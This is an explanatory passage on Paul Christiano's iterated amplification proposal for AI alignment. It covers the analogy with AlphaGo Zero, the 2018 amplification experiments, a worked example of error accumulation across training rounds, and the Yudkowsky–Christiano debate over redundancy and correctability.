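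### Iterated amplification

Many questions have no exact checker, including questions about what people would want. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed iterated amplification for such cases and compared it with AlphaGo Zero in a 2017 essay, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*. In one version, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of a model, and combines their answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps with harder questions in the next round.

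In Christiano's comparison, the model corresponds to the policy network, and consulting many copies of the model corresponds to the tree search. Both loops train a fast system to imitate a slower, better system built from the fast one. He hoped that if the slow process kept the model aligned with what people want while making it more capable, repeating the loop could produce a powerful system without anyone having to specify a correct reward function.

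The comparison leaves out AlphaGo Zero's value target, the result of a finished game. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei describe their method as closely related to Expert Iteration, except that it has no external reward function. Their system learned several algorithmic tasks, such as finding shortest paths, without seeing the correct answers in training. This is evidence that the loop can work when there is a reliable way to split the problem. The researchers could also check these results, which they could not do for the questions the method is meant for.

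Whether errors would accumulate depends on how the slow process combines answers. Suppose each copy is initially wrong 1% of the time, a question needs three correct sub-answers, and each round of training adds another 1% of errors. The error rate grows to about 4% after one round, 12% after two and 34% after three. If three copies instead answer each sub-question, the majority wins, and their mistakes are independent, the error rate stays close to 1.1%.

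Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that small flaws in imitating a person could become serious once a system combined many of the imitations. Christiano held that the imitation needn't be perfect. He proposed using redundant copies to make failures rarer, and argued that a model whose goals include staying open to human correction would help people find its remaining faults.

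The redundancy argument holds only if the copies fail on different questions. If all three copies make the same mistake, voting doesn't remove it, and the error rate grows as if there had been no vote. Copies of one model share their training, as R-Zero's ten answers do, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Christiano's second argument doesn't require independence, but it requires the model to stay willing to accept correction after every round of training, which the shortest-path experiments did not test.
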